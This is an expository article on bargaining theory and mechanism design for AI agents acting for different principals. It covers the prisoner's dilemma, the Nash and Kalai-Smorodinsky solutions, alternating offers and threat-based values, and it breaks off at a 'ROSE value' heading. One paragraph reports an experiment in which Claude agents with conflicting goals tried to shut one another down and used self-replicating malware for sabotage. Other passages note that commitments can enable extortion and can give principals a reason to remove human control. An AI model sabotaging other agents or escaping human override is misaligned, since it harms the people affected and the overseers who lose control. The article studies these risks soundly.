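# Bargaining and mechanism design among AI agents that do not fully trust one another

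## What agents must agree on, and what they may distrust

In bargaining among AI agents, software systems that act for different people or organisations settle on a joint course of action, such as a price, a division of work or a share of some resource. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Most of the theory comes from two older fields, game theory and mechanism design. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, a designer instead starts from a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will bring it about.

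Such bargaining already happens on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, announced in April 2026, Claude models spent a week buying and selling belongings for employees in the company's San Francisco office. There were 69 participants, each with $100 in gift cards, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*. Claude interviewed them beforehand about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. The principals were colleagues, and one company had built the agents and ran the market. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers two firms that train negotiating systems separately and release them without coordinating. An agent in that position has much less reason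 to trust what the other side or the market operator tells it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, or here for the player's principal.

Suppose that agents A and B each hold data that the other could use. Each starts with a payoff of 1. Sending the data costs the sender 1 and is worth 2 to the receiver, and each must decide before seeing what the other has done. To send is to cooperate and to withhold is to defect. The payoffs, with A's first, are those of the prisoner's dilemma:

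| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for A whatever B does (game theorists call such an action dominant), and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that recent language models consistently defect when they play such dilemmas once.

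Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies (one per agent) in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. It is also wasteful, because moving from 1 each to 2 each would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. An outcome that allows no such change is Pareto efficient. Efficiency is a weak standard that does not require fairness. The outcome in which A gets 3 and B gets nothing is also efficient, because any change that helps B makes A worse off.

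Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "conflict" to mean any inefficient outcome among agents whose interests only partly overlap. Examples include mutual defection, lawsuits, wars and the exhaustion of a shared resource. They argue that building agents which serve their principals faithfully will not prevent conflict, since faithful agents inherit their principals' quarrels. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, offers the Cuban Missile Crisis as a human parallel, in which two governments came close to nuclear war even though both would have regarded it as a catastrophe.

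Even a slight divergence between agents' interests can leave both much worse off. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, or 2 if both chose the same level. At level 7 both agents get 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10 and leaves its partner with 6. The partner's best reply to a 6 is a 5, which gives it 9, and each agent keeps gaining by undercutting the other until both choose level 0 and get 2 each, which is the game's only equilibrium. A bonus of 4 is large relative to a scale of 7, but the same thing happens on a scale of any length, so the agents' interest in undercutting can be arbitrarily small relative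 to their interest in quality.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic put several Claude agents in a shared codebase and told some to convert it to one programming language and others to convert it to another. The agents tried to shut one another down and resorted to sabotage with self-replicating malware. Because Anthropic set up the conflict on purpose, the result is evidence of how far agents may go when their goals conflict, but not of how often this will happen in ordinary use.

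### The division problem

The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious deal to make, but most negotiations leave more to settle. Suppose that A and B can rent a machine for ten hours, but only if they rent it together. An hour is worth 1 to A and ½ to B, and B has at most eight hours of work for the machine. If A's payoff is x and B's is y, then A uses x hours and B uses 2y hours. The possible deals are therefore all pairs (x, y) with x ≥ 0, 0 ≤ y ≤ 4 and x + 2y ≤ 10.

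If the agents reach no deal, neither gets the machine and the payoffs are (0, 0). Game theorists call this pair the disagreement point. It limits what an agent will accept. If A could get 3 elsewhere, it would turn down any deal that gave it 2.

The efficient deals lie on a straight line from (10, 0), where A has the machine to itself, to (2, 4), where B has all the hours it can use. Along that line, each extra unit for B means two fewer for A. The pairs (3, 3) and (1, 4) are possible but inefficient, since each leaves an hour idle that A could use without taking anything from B. Neither agent has a reason to prefer an inefficient deal to every efficient one, but they have opposite preferences among the efficient deals.

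### Lies, broken promises and a partial referee

A's first worry is that B may lie about what it wants. How much an hour is worth to B is private information that A cannot check. Suppose the agents have agreed to divide the hours so that both gain equally. If both report honestly, A gets 3⅓ hours and B gets 6⅔, and each gains 3⅓. If B instead claims that an hour is worth only ⅓ to it, the rule gives B 7½ hours and A 2½. B's real payoff rises to 3.75, and A's falls to 2.5.

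Private information also hurts honest agents. Hammond and colleagues use the example of a used car. The owner of a sound car would gladly reveal its condition, but the buyer cannot rely on the owner's word, because the owner of a bad car would say the same. A sale that would have suited both may therefore fall through. Such messages, which carry no penalty and bind no one, are called cheap talk. Mechanism design offers a remedy in the incentive-compatible mechanism, a rule under which each agent does best by reporting its private information truthfully. Dividing the reported gains equally does not meet this condition.

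B may also be honest about its wishes and then break its promise. Before playing the prisoner's dilemma, A and B can each promise to send the data, but the promise doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so defection still dominates. A commitment would help. Hammond and colleagues define one as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it becomes impossible or costly, and they call it credible when others believe that the agent will follow through. For instance, suppose each agent deposits 2 with a third party and forfeits the deposit if it withholds its data. If the other agent cooperates, defecting now yields 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating yields 2. If the other agent defects, defecting yields 1 − 2 = −1, while cooperating yields 0, so cooperation is now the dominant action for both.

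That deposit scheme is a simple contract, an enforced agreement on payments that depend on what the agents do. The agents can also make promises credible by handing their decisions to a mediator that acts for both, or by submitting programs that read one another and cooperate only under the right conditions. Repeated dealings and a public record of past conduct also help, where they exist. All of these methods change the game without changing the agents' aims. Tewolde's reason for this approach is that whoever runs a platform open to anyone cannot assume that every agent on it has received the same moral instructions, or that such instructions will hold up under pressure to earn more.

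Somebody has to hold the deposits, though, and B may be colluding with the holder. If the holder secretly returns B's money after B has withheld its data, A is back in the original dilemma with a payoff of 0, and is worse off in one respect because it cooperated believing it was protected. A referee who collects confidential reports can similarly harm A by passing its figures to B. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists communication as a way to overcome mistrust and deception, commitments as a way to overcome the temptation to renege, and institutions, from informal norms to legal systems, as a support for cooperation in general; but an institution protects only those who can rely on the people or software running it.

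Several tools deal with an untrustworthy referee. A credible mechanism is one whose referee cannot gain by departing from the announced rules in ways no participant would detect. Secure multiparty computation removes the referee by using a cryptographic protocol that lets the parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to anyone. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs a stated program and proves to outsiders which program it runs, so the parties trust the hardware and its maker instead of a referee. None of these tools makes B truthful by itself. Even a perfectly sealed computation will produce a wrong division if B's report is false, so designs for wary agents usually need more than one tool.

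Complete honesty would not guarantee a deal either. Suppose A and B know each other's payoffs exactly and keep every promise. A thinks equal hours are fair and insists on 5 hours, while B thinks equal gains are fair and insists on 6⅔. Their demands add up to 11⅔ hours, but the machine has only ten available, so if neither gives way, both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, a clash between principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. Bargaining solutions, which are rules that pick one outcome from the feasible set given the disagreement point, are useful here, as are devices for choosing among equilibria, such as a coin toss that both agents can see.

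### How AI agents differ from human bargainers

In principle, game theory applies to any kind of player, but *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) points out that for most of the field's history, theorists had in mind people, or organisations in which people made the decisions. AI agents differ from these players in several ways, some of which support trust and some of which undermine it.

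Copying an agent costs very little compared with training it, and a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. An agent may therefore bargain with a near-copy of itself, which hardly ever happens to a person. Whether that should change its behaviour is disputed. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, an agent might reason that the copy will probably make the same choice it does, so it should cooperate. This reasoning is sound under evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates about the world, but not under causal decision theory, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's and defecting still gives a better outcome against any given choice.

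Reputation is also weaker when agents are easy to copy, because a principal can discard an agent with a bad record and launch a new one under another name. Hammond and colleagues suggest unique identifiers for agents partly for this reason. But an agent that provably erases what it learns could, unlike a human negotiator, look at a rival's confidential figures, report whether a deal is possible and keep nothing.

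An agent can sometimes read another agent's code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare this to one company reading another's bylaws. The agent can also run the code to see what the other does, and Conitzer and Oesterheld analyze the effect of this in a well-known experiment called the trust game. Player 1 may send $10 to player 2, the amount triples, and player 2 may return as much of the $30 as it likes. By the standard analysis, player 2 returns nothing, player 1 foresees this and sends nothing, and both lose a gain they could have shared. But if player 1 can simulate player 2 first, player 2 cannot be sure, when it receives $30, that it is not in the simulation. If it is, returning a good sum persuades player 1 to send real money. How much this influences player 2 depends on the probability it assigns to being simulated, and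 theorists disagree about how to calculate it.

It is uncertain how much of this will carry over to real systems. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) treats full transparency as often unrealistic and partial transparency as common. Hammond and colleagues (2025) found that letting agents read each other's code had no practical applications yet. They also note that a principal may claim to run one agent while running another, so published code is of little use without some proof that it is the code actually being run.

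Software can also bind an agent more tightly than a promise binds a person, because a programmer can delete an option outright. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a form of disarmament in which two sides take turns removing actions from their own repertoires, each checking the other's last step before taking its next. They note that successive code changes suit this procedure well. An agent that can bind itself in this way can also commit to threats, which makes the same ability useful for extortion. Hammond and colleagues observe that some commitments are credible only to the extent that no human can cancel them, which gives principals a reason to give up control over their agents.

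## Rules for dividing the gains

With a bargaining solution, A and B don't have to haggle over their rented machine. Economists usually defend such a rule by listing a few properties, called axioms, that they think any acceptable rule should have, and then proving that only this rule has them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that the result can serve either as a prediction of what rational bargainers will do or as advice from an arbitrator. Designers who build a rule into their agents are using it as advice.

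### The Nash solution

The best-known rule comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. If the disagreement payoffs are d_A and d_B, the Nash solution is the feasible pair (x, y), with neither agent below its disagreement payoff, that maximises the product of the gains:

(x − d_A)(y − d_B)

In the machine example, both disagreement payoffs are 0, so the product is xy. Efficient deals have x = 10 − 2y, which makes the product 10y − 2y². This is largest at y = 2.5, so the solution gives payoffs of (5, 2.5), or five hours each.

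Multiplying gains looks arbitrary, but Nash derived the product from four axioms:

- Efficiency: the rule picks an efficient deal.
- Symmetry: if the two agents are in identical positions, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: multiplying an agent's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change which deal the rule picks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one does not, the rule still picks it.

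These axioms force the answer in the machine example. Scale invariance lets us measure A's payoff in units of 5 and B's in units of 2.5, so the point (5, 2.5) becomes (1, 1) and the limit x + 2y ≤ 10 becomes x + y ≤ 2. Without B's cap of eight hours, the feasible set is a symmetric triangle, and (1, 1) is the solution because it is the only efficient deal with equal payoffs. Restoring the cap removes some deals but not (1, 1), so by independence it is still the solution. The general proof works the same way, by placing the feasible set inside a symmetric one. The feasible set must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and Nash ensures this by letting the bargainers agree on lotteries between deals.

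The Nash solution does not require equal numerical gains. In Nash's example, Bill trades Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that Nash's rule still follows if the efficiency axiom is replaced with the requirement that both agents gain from the deal. The symmetry axiom assumes that the bargainers are equally skilled. Without it, the other axioms also permit weighted versions of the rule, which maximise (x − d_A)^p (y − d_B)^(1−p) for some weight p between 0 and 1. With p = 0.6, the solution to the machine problem is (6, 2).

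### Proportional gains, equal gains and the largest total

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule under which each agent gets the same fraction of its best feasible gain. Let b_A be the most that A could get in any deal B would accept, and b_B the same for B. The solution is the efficient pair for which

(x − d_A) / (b_A − d_A) = (y − d_B) / (b_B − d_B)

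With the machine, A could get at most 10 and B at most 4, so x must be 2.5 times y. This gives (5.56, 2.22), which is about 56% of each agent's maximum.

The egalitarian solution, from *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977), gives both agents the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. In the machine example, this is the equal-gains division described earlier, (3.33, 3.33). Requiring equal gains can waste machine time. If B had only four hours of work, its payoff could not exceed 2, and the rule would pick (2, 2), leaving the machine idle for four hours that A could have used without reducing B's payoff. The rule therefore satisfies only a weak form of efficiency, which rules out a deal only if another deal would make both agents better off.

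The utilitarian solution maximises the sum x + y. Every hour is worth more to A, so A gets all ten and the result is (10, 0). As Kıbrıs notes, this rule ignores the disagreement point. If B could get 1 elsewhere, the rule would still give (10, 0) and B would walk away. Restricting the choice to deals that both would accept gives (8, 1).

| Rule | Payoffs (A, B) | Hours (A, B) | Payoffs without B's cap | Hours if B's payoffs are doubled |
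|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5, 2.5 | 5, 5 | 5, 2.5 | 5, 5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 5.56, 2.22 | 5.56, 4.44 | 5, 2.5 | 5.56, 4.44 |
| Egalitarian | 3.33, 3.33 | 3.33, 6.67 | 3.33, 3.33 | 5, 5 |
| Utilitarian | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | any efficient split |

Money can remove much of this disagreement. If payoffs are in money and A can pay B, A can take all ten hours and pay B 5, for payoffs of (5, 5). Once such payments are allowed, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give this outcome, which also has the largest possible total. Nash found that bargainers with a common medium of exchange should end up with the same money profit. The rules give different answers when the agents have no good way to compensate each other.

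### Options that nobody takes

Suppose B finds enough extra work to use all ten hours, which raises its best feasible payoff from 4 to 5. The Nash solution stays the same, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution shifts from (5.56, 2.22) to (5, 2.5). B gains from being able to use a ninth and tenth hour, even though it never receives more than five hours.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out this shift. Nash defended the axiom by arguing that two agents who would settle on a certain deal should also be willing to promise beforehand not to pursue some of the other deals, and that this promise should not change where they settle. The usual objection is that a deal can affect the bargaining even if it isn't chosen. For example, B can ask A for something in return for giving up a claim to all ten hours.

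Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with monotonicity, which requires that an agent not end up with less when new deals become possible and the other agent's best feasible gain stays the same. Their proof resembles Nash's. They rescale payoffs so that each agent's best gain is 1, and first consider only no deal, each agent's best deal, the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal and the lotteries among them. This set is symmetric, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal is its solution. Restoring the other deals leaves both best gains at 1, so by monotonicity neither agent may end up with less. Because the deal is efficient, neither can get more unless the other gets less, so the solution does not change.

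The Nash solution can violate monotonicity. Suppose the efficient deals run in straight lines from (0, 10) to (7.5, 7.5) and on to (10, 0), so that the Nash solution is (7.5, 7.5). The agents then discover better deals, and the efficient deals now run in a straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 7). Every old deal is still available, but the product of the payoffs is now largest at (10, 7), so B's payoff falls from 7.5 to 7. If B had made the discovery alone, it would have had a reason to hide it. With the new deals, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both agents 7.69.

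But an agent can also lose under that rule when an improvement raises the other agent's best gain. Suppose that at first A has only five hours of work, while B has eight. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (3.85, 3.08). If A then finds work for all ten hours, the solution becomes (5.56, 2.22), and B loses more than a quarter of its payoff. Of the four rules, only the egalitarian rule guarantees that no agent loses when new deals appear. It also satisfies independence, but not scale invariance. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* notes that some sacrifice is unavoidable because independence and monotonicity are incompatible within the class of standard solutions, which includes both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules.

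### Comparing payoffs between agents

When nobody knows how to compare the agents' payoffs, a rule without scale invariance can divide the gains differently depending on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose B's designer had recorded its payoffs on a scale twice as large, so that an hour counted as 1 for B too. B would make the same choices as before. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules would assign the same hours, but the egalitarian rule would give B 1⅔ fewer hours, and the utilitarian rule would rank all efficient deals equally. If the designer had tripled the original numbers instead, the utilitarian rule would give B all eight hours it can use.

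*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a fundamental split in bargaining theory. In the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, payoffs represent only each agent's own preferences, while in the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions they have a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay.

One developer running both agents could define a common unit for their rewards, but two separate designers will each have chosen a scale for their own purposes. Watching the agents act will not reveal how the scales relate, because multiplying all of an agent's rewards by 100 leaves its best choices unchanged. Each designer also has a motive to pick a favourable scale, since small numbers help an agent under the egalitarian rule and large ones help it under the utilitarian rule. Willingness to pay supplies a common unit, but a rich principal will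 pay more than a poor one for the same benefit.

*Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (Shapley, 1967) distinguishes utility comparisons that aim at efficiency, meaning the largest total, from those that aim at an equitable division. The Nash solution can be understood as the deal that achieves both on a single scale. If B's payoffs are doubled, five hours each gives the agents equal gains and the largest total, and no other deal over the machine can do both on any scale. The Nash rule therefore uses an exchange rate between the agents' payoffs, but that rate comes from the trade-offs available to them and doesn't show whose need is greater.

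### Alternating offers

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed bargaining without the referee that applying any of these rules seems to require. A proposes a deal and B accepts or rejects it. If B rejects it, B makes the next proposal, and they alternate until one accepts. Suppose that each round of delay multiplies both agents' payoffs by δ, a number below 1 that is closer to 1 the more patient they are.

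Rubinstein looked for equilibria without empty threats, in which each agent's plan is its best one from every point in the negotiation onwards. B cannot then credibly refuse an offer that is better than what it would get by waiting. So A offers B exactly what waiting is worth, and B does the same when it is B's turn. If A's offer is (x₁, y₁) and B's is (x₂, y₂), then

y₁ = δy₂ and x₂ = δx₁.

Both offers are efficient, so each also satisfies x + 2y = 10. Solving these equations gives A's offer as x₁ = 10/(1 + δ) and y₁ = 5δ/(1 + δ), which B accepts at once. With δ = 0.5 the deal is (6.67, 1.67), and A benefits substantially from moving first. With δ = 0.9 it is (5.26, 2.37), and with δ = 0.99 it is (5.03, 2.49). As δ approaches 1, the deal approaches the Nash solution, (5, 2.5).

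This follows from the two conditions, which imply that x₁y₁ and x₂y₂ both equal δx₁y₂, so the two offers always have the same product of gains. The offers lie on either side of the deal with the highest product and approach it as δ approaches 1. Kıbrıs credits the general result to Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, who proved it in 1986.

So two agents can reach the Nash solution without agreeing on it as a principle, but the result depends on how delay hurts them. If A's payoffs shrink by 1% a round and B's by 2%, A's opening offer becomes (6.71, 1.64), close to a weighted Nash solution with a weight of two-thirds on A. Rubinstein proved that if each round instead subtracts a fixed amount from each agent's payoff, a first mover that loses even slightly less per round than its opponent gets everything. An agent that pays a flat computing fee per message may be closer to this case than to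 the one with percentage losses.

The model also assumes that nothing strategic happens while the agents disagree. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* lets them play a game during each round that ends without a deal, and finds that patient agents can then have many equilibria. Some of these are inefficient, with long delays even though both agents are rational and fully informed. Nash's axioms extend to more than two agents, but according to Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, no model of the bargaining process has become standard for groups of that size.

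### A mediator that sees only directions

A scale-invariant rule selects the same outcome when an agent's payoffs are multiplied by a positive constant, but may select a different one when they are transformed nonlinearly. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff t between 0 and 1. If the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both set the tariff at ½. If the candidate's payoff is √t instead, it still prefers higher tariffs, but the Nash tariff falls to ⅓ and the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff to 0.38. In classical theory this change is reasonable because the curvature of √t means that the candidate dislikes risk. But if a developer fitted the payoff function to human comparisons, or wrote it by hand to make training easier, its curvature may have nothing to do with the agent's attitude to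 risk.

Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, therefore designed a mediator that never sees payoffs. The agents are choosing a point x in some space of decisions, such as a division of a fund among stocks. Each agent i has a hidden cost that it wants to keep low and a favourite point xᵢ*. At the current proposal, the mediator learns only the direction in which each agent would most like to move, expressed as an arrow uᵢ of length 1. It then moves the proposal by

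α · Σᵢ (distance from x to xᵢ*) · uᵢ(x),

where α is a step size that shrinks over time, and repeats. Agents further from their favourites get more weight. Without the weights, two agents pulling in opposite directions along a line would cancel each other out everywhere, and the process would stop wherever it began.

In a simple example, two agents choose a point x between 0 and 1. Their costs are x² and (x − 1)², or 1 each if they fail to agree. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and direction-based solutions are all 0.5. Squaring the first agent's cost, to x⁴, leaves its ranking of points unchanged but moves the Nash solution to about 0.596 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about 0.618. The direction-based solution stays at 0.5. The directions that lower each agent's cost are the same in both problems, so no method that uses only those directions can find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution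 in every case. Gupta and colleagues prove this in general.

Any resting point of the proposed method is provably "Pareto stationary", meaning that some weighted average of the agents' cost gradients is zero there. If the costs are strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with no flat stretches), such a point is efficient. The solution treats agents symmetrically and does not change under any order-preserving transformation of their costs. It also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if there is only one resting point.

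They also claim that the process converges from any starting point if the costs are smooth and strongly convex, but the proof has a gap. It requires a certain quantity to be positive in every direction, and they check only the directions parallel and perpendicular to an agent's gradient. For the cost ½(x² + 20y²) at the point (1, 0.05), the quantity is negative in the direction (1, 0.47), so the proof fails, although the claim may still be true.

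The direction-based method gets its robustness from measuring distances between decisions instead of payoffs, so its answer depends on how the mediator describes the decisions. If two agents' favourite prices are $1 and $100, they meet at $50.50 when the mediator works in dollars and at $10 when it works in logarithms. Rules that use only payoffs have a different problem. Kıbrıs recounts Shapley's 1969 result that if such a rule for two agents is unaffected by every order-preserving transformation, it must either always pick disagreement or always favour the same agent completely. The direction-based method also ignores the disagreement point. In the example above, if the first agent's cost of failing to agree were 0.2, it would reject the proposal of 0.5, which has a cost of 0.25 for it, although both agents would accept 0.4.

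The mediator can estimate the arrows by asking each agent which of two points it prefers. Gupta and colleagues tested this on simulated investors dividing a fund among 5 to 50 stocks, with 100 scenarios for each number of stocks. Asking more questions brought the result closer to the one the exact arrows would give, and adding stocks made this harder. Their largest setting allowed 10,000 questions per investor at each of up to 1,000 steps, or up to ten million questions per investor, which software could answer but a human principal could not.

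The investors answered truthfully, as the theory assumes. An agent gains nothing by exaggerating how strongly it feels, but it can gain by lying about its favourite point. When the options lie along a line, the process settles midway between the two stated favourites. If the true favourites are 0 and 0.8, the result is 0.4, but the second agent can move it to 0.5 by claiming to want 1.

### Honest inputs, an agreed rule and enforcement

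The classical solutions depend on honesty too, since Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes. Myerson's *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (1984) extended the Nash solution to agents with private information. In this version, the agents choose an incentive-compatible mechanism instead of a payoff pair, and the mechanism must be both equitable and efficient when payoffs are measured on adjusted scales that Myerson calls virtual utilities. When one of the four formulas is applied directly to reported payoffs, an agent may gain by misreporting. Except under the utilitarian rule, it may also gain by changing the disagreement point.

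The agents must also agree on a rule. In the dispute over the machine, A does best under the utilitarian rule, followed by Kalai-Smorodinsky, Nash and the egalitarian rule. B's ranking is the reverse, so choosing a rule can restart the original dispute. Kıbrıs describes a game by van Damme in which each agent names a rule, and whenever the two rules conflict, neither agent can afterwards get more than its own rule gave it. When both agents choose from a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both to name Nash's. However, this settles the choice only for agents that have already accepted van Damme's procedure.

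The Nash solution specifies each agent's share but provides no way to enforce it, even if both agents report honest figures and agree to the division. If A has the machine first, nothing in the solution makes A hand it over after five hours.

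## Threats and the disagreement point

So far A and B have taken their disagreement point, (0, 0), as given. Suppose A can make B lose 1 if the talks fail, for example by disrupting some of B's other work. The Nash solution now maximises x(y + 1) instead of xy. With x = 10 − 2y, this product is 10 + 8y − 2y², which is largest at y = 2, so the deal moves from (5, 2.5) to (6, 2). The threat gains A an hour of machine time, even though A never carries it out because the agents still reach a deal.

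For disagreement points close to this one, A's payoff under the Nash solution is

x = 5 + ½d_A − d_B

Each unit of threatened harm to B therefore adds 1 to A's payoff, while each unit of harm to A itself subtracts only ½. Even a threat that would make both agents lose 1 moves the deal in A's favour, to (5.5, 2.25). If B alone can make A lose 2, the deal is (4, 3). If A can also make B lose 1, the deal returns to (5, 2.5), but a breakdown would now leave the agents with (−2, −1) instead of (0, 0).

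A also gains from its threat under other rules. When B's no-deal payoff falls to −1, the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal moves from (5.56, 2.22) to (6, 2), and the egalitarian deal moves from (3.33, 3.33) to (4, 3). The utilitarian deal stays at (10, 0), where B already received 0.

### Committing to threats

In 1972, Harsanyi and Selten distinguished between fixed and variable threats, as quoted by Kalai and Kalai (2011) in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*. Threats are fixed if the situation determines what happens without a deal, and variable if each side can choose among several ways to retaliate and commit to one of them.

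Nash modelled variable threats in 1953. Each player first commits to an action it will take if there is no agreement. After learning each other's threats, the players make their demands. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both must carry out their threats. The threats determine the disagreement point, and the players expect the Nash solution for that point. Since the deal will be efficient in any case, a threat that improves it for A must worsen it for B. In the machine example, A looks for threats that make ½d_A − d_B large and B looks for threats that make it small, rather than choosing what each would like to happen if the talks failed.

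The model depends on players being committed to their threats. If A could reconsider after B refused to pay, A would not carry out an attack that also hurt itself, so B could safely refuse. Rubinstein's model of alternating offers excludes such empty threats. A program that carries out its threat automatically cannot reconsider, which gives each side a reason to commit before the other does. Nash avoided that race by having both players commit at the same time.

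*Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2010) presents a bargaining procedure for any number of players that also relies on commitment to threats. When players can pay one another, Hart and Mas-Colell link the procedure to the Shapley value, which gives each player the average amount it adds by joining the group, across all possible joining orders.

### The cooperative-competitive value

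Raiffa in 1953, and Kalai and Rosenthal in 1978, built models like Nash's but applied different bargaining solutions to the threats. The three models can give different answers, but they agree when payoffs are transferable. This means that payoffs are in money, each player values every extra dollar equally, and either can pay the other any amount. Kalai and Kalai found a formula for the shared answer. If a and b are the players' payoffs from some combination of actions, then

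a = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2

b = (a + b)/2 − (a − b)/2

Half the sum of A's and B's payoffs is the same for both players, so a game with only those payoffs would be pure teamwork. Half the difference between their payoffs, which A gains and B loses, makes a game of pure rivalry. The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, gives A the best result of the teamwork game plus the minimax value of the rivalry game, and gives B the same teamwork result minus that minimax value. The minimax value is the most that A can guarantee itself in the rivalry game whatever B does, choosing its action at random if that helps.

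Suppose that A can either cooperate or attack, and B has no choice to make:

| A's action | Payoffs (A, B) | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Attack | −1, −5 | −3 | 2 |

The largest half-sum is 4, and A can guarantee a half-difference of 2, so the coco value is (6, 2). A cooperates, and B pays it 2 to avoid an attack that would have left A 5 worse off than cooperating.

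A threat has no value under this formula if carrying it out would hurt the attacker more than the victim. Kalai and Kalai compare two games in which A can either give both players 2 or attack, which leaves B with 0. If the attack leaves A with 2, the coco value is (3, 1). If it leaves A with a large loss, the coco value is (2, 2). An older method, based only on what each player can secure for itself, gives (3, 1) in both games because it doesn't account for A's loss from attacking.

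The threat is often ordinary competition. In another of their examples, two hot-dog sellers choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100, and split the customers if they choose the same place. One earns $1 per hot dog and the other earns $2. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where they make $50 and $100. They would make $240 in total if the more profitable seller went to the beach and the other went to the airport. The coco value gives them $95 and $145, so each gains $45, and the seller at the beach pays the one at the airport $55.

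Kalai and Kalai prove that only the coco value satisfies a certain list of axioms. Besides efficiency, the list for games without private information includes the following:

- Adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to its value.
- A player never loses by gaining an extra action.
- An action that only duplicates a mixture of existing actions makes no difference.
- A player whose payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome gets at least as high a value.

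In the attack example, these axioms determine the answer. A is never more than 4 ahead of B, so its value cannot be more than 4 above B's. The total is 8, so A gets at most 6. Two changes to the game show that A also gets at least 6. The first gives B a new action that produces (6, 2) whatever A does. This cannot hurt B, and the total is still 8, so it cannot help A. The second removes A's option to cooperate, which cannot help A either. The only outcomes left are (−1, −5) and (6, 2), and A is 4 ahead in both, so A gets 6. Since neither change helped A, it must have had at least 6 in the original game.

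Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom about extra actions with the example of two neighbours who share a lawn. If only one waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both or neither water it, both get 0. The coco value is (3, 3). Now suppose B's sprinkler breaks. A would water the lawn for its own benefit, giving (1, 5), but the coco value is still (3, 3) because A can threaten to leave the lawn dry. A rule that gave (1, 5) would reward B for its broken sprinkler, so each neighbour would have a reason to break its own. Kalai and Kalai concede that a demand for payment might seem unfair if A owned the lawn and B only enjoyed looking at it.

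But the same axiom can reward A for building a weapon. If the weapon let A do 100 more damage to B, so that an attack gave (−1, −105), the coco value would be (56, −48). A would have a reason to spend up to 50 on the weapon, and B would pay far more than it gains from A's cooperation.

B might not pay in practice. In one of Kalai and Kalai's protocols, each player says whether it will take part and names an action that it must take if either player declines. If B expects A to take part and name the attack, B should also take part, because it gets 2 by joining and −5 by declining. But in another equilibrium, both decline, A cooperates and B keeps its 4.

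The coco formula also needs transferable payoffs, which A and B do not have if they can only divide machine hours. However, it agrees with the Nash solution if B's payoffs are converted at the rate in the machine example, where A gives up two units for each unit B gains. In A's units, the total is 10 and the threat would reduce B's payoff by 2, so the formula gives A 5 + 1 = 6 and B 5 − 1 = 4, which is 2 in B's own units. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (Rachmilevitch, 2025) connects the two ideas more formally by defining a similar decomposition for bargaining solutions and deriving an axiom from it. The Nash solution is the only one that both satisfies this axiom and does not depend on the scales of the agents' payoffs.

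### The ROSE value

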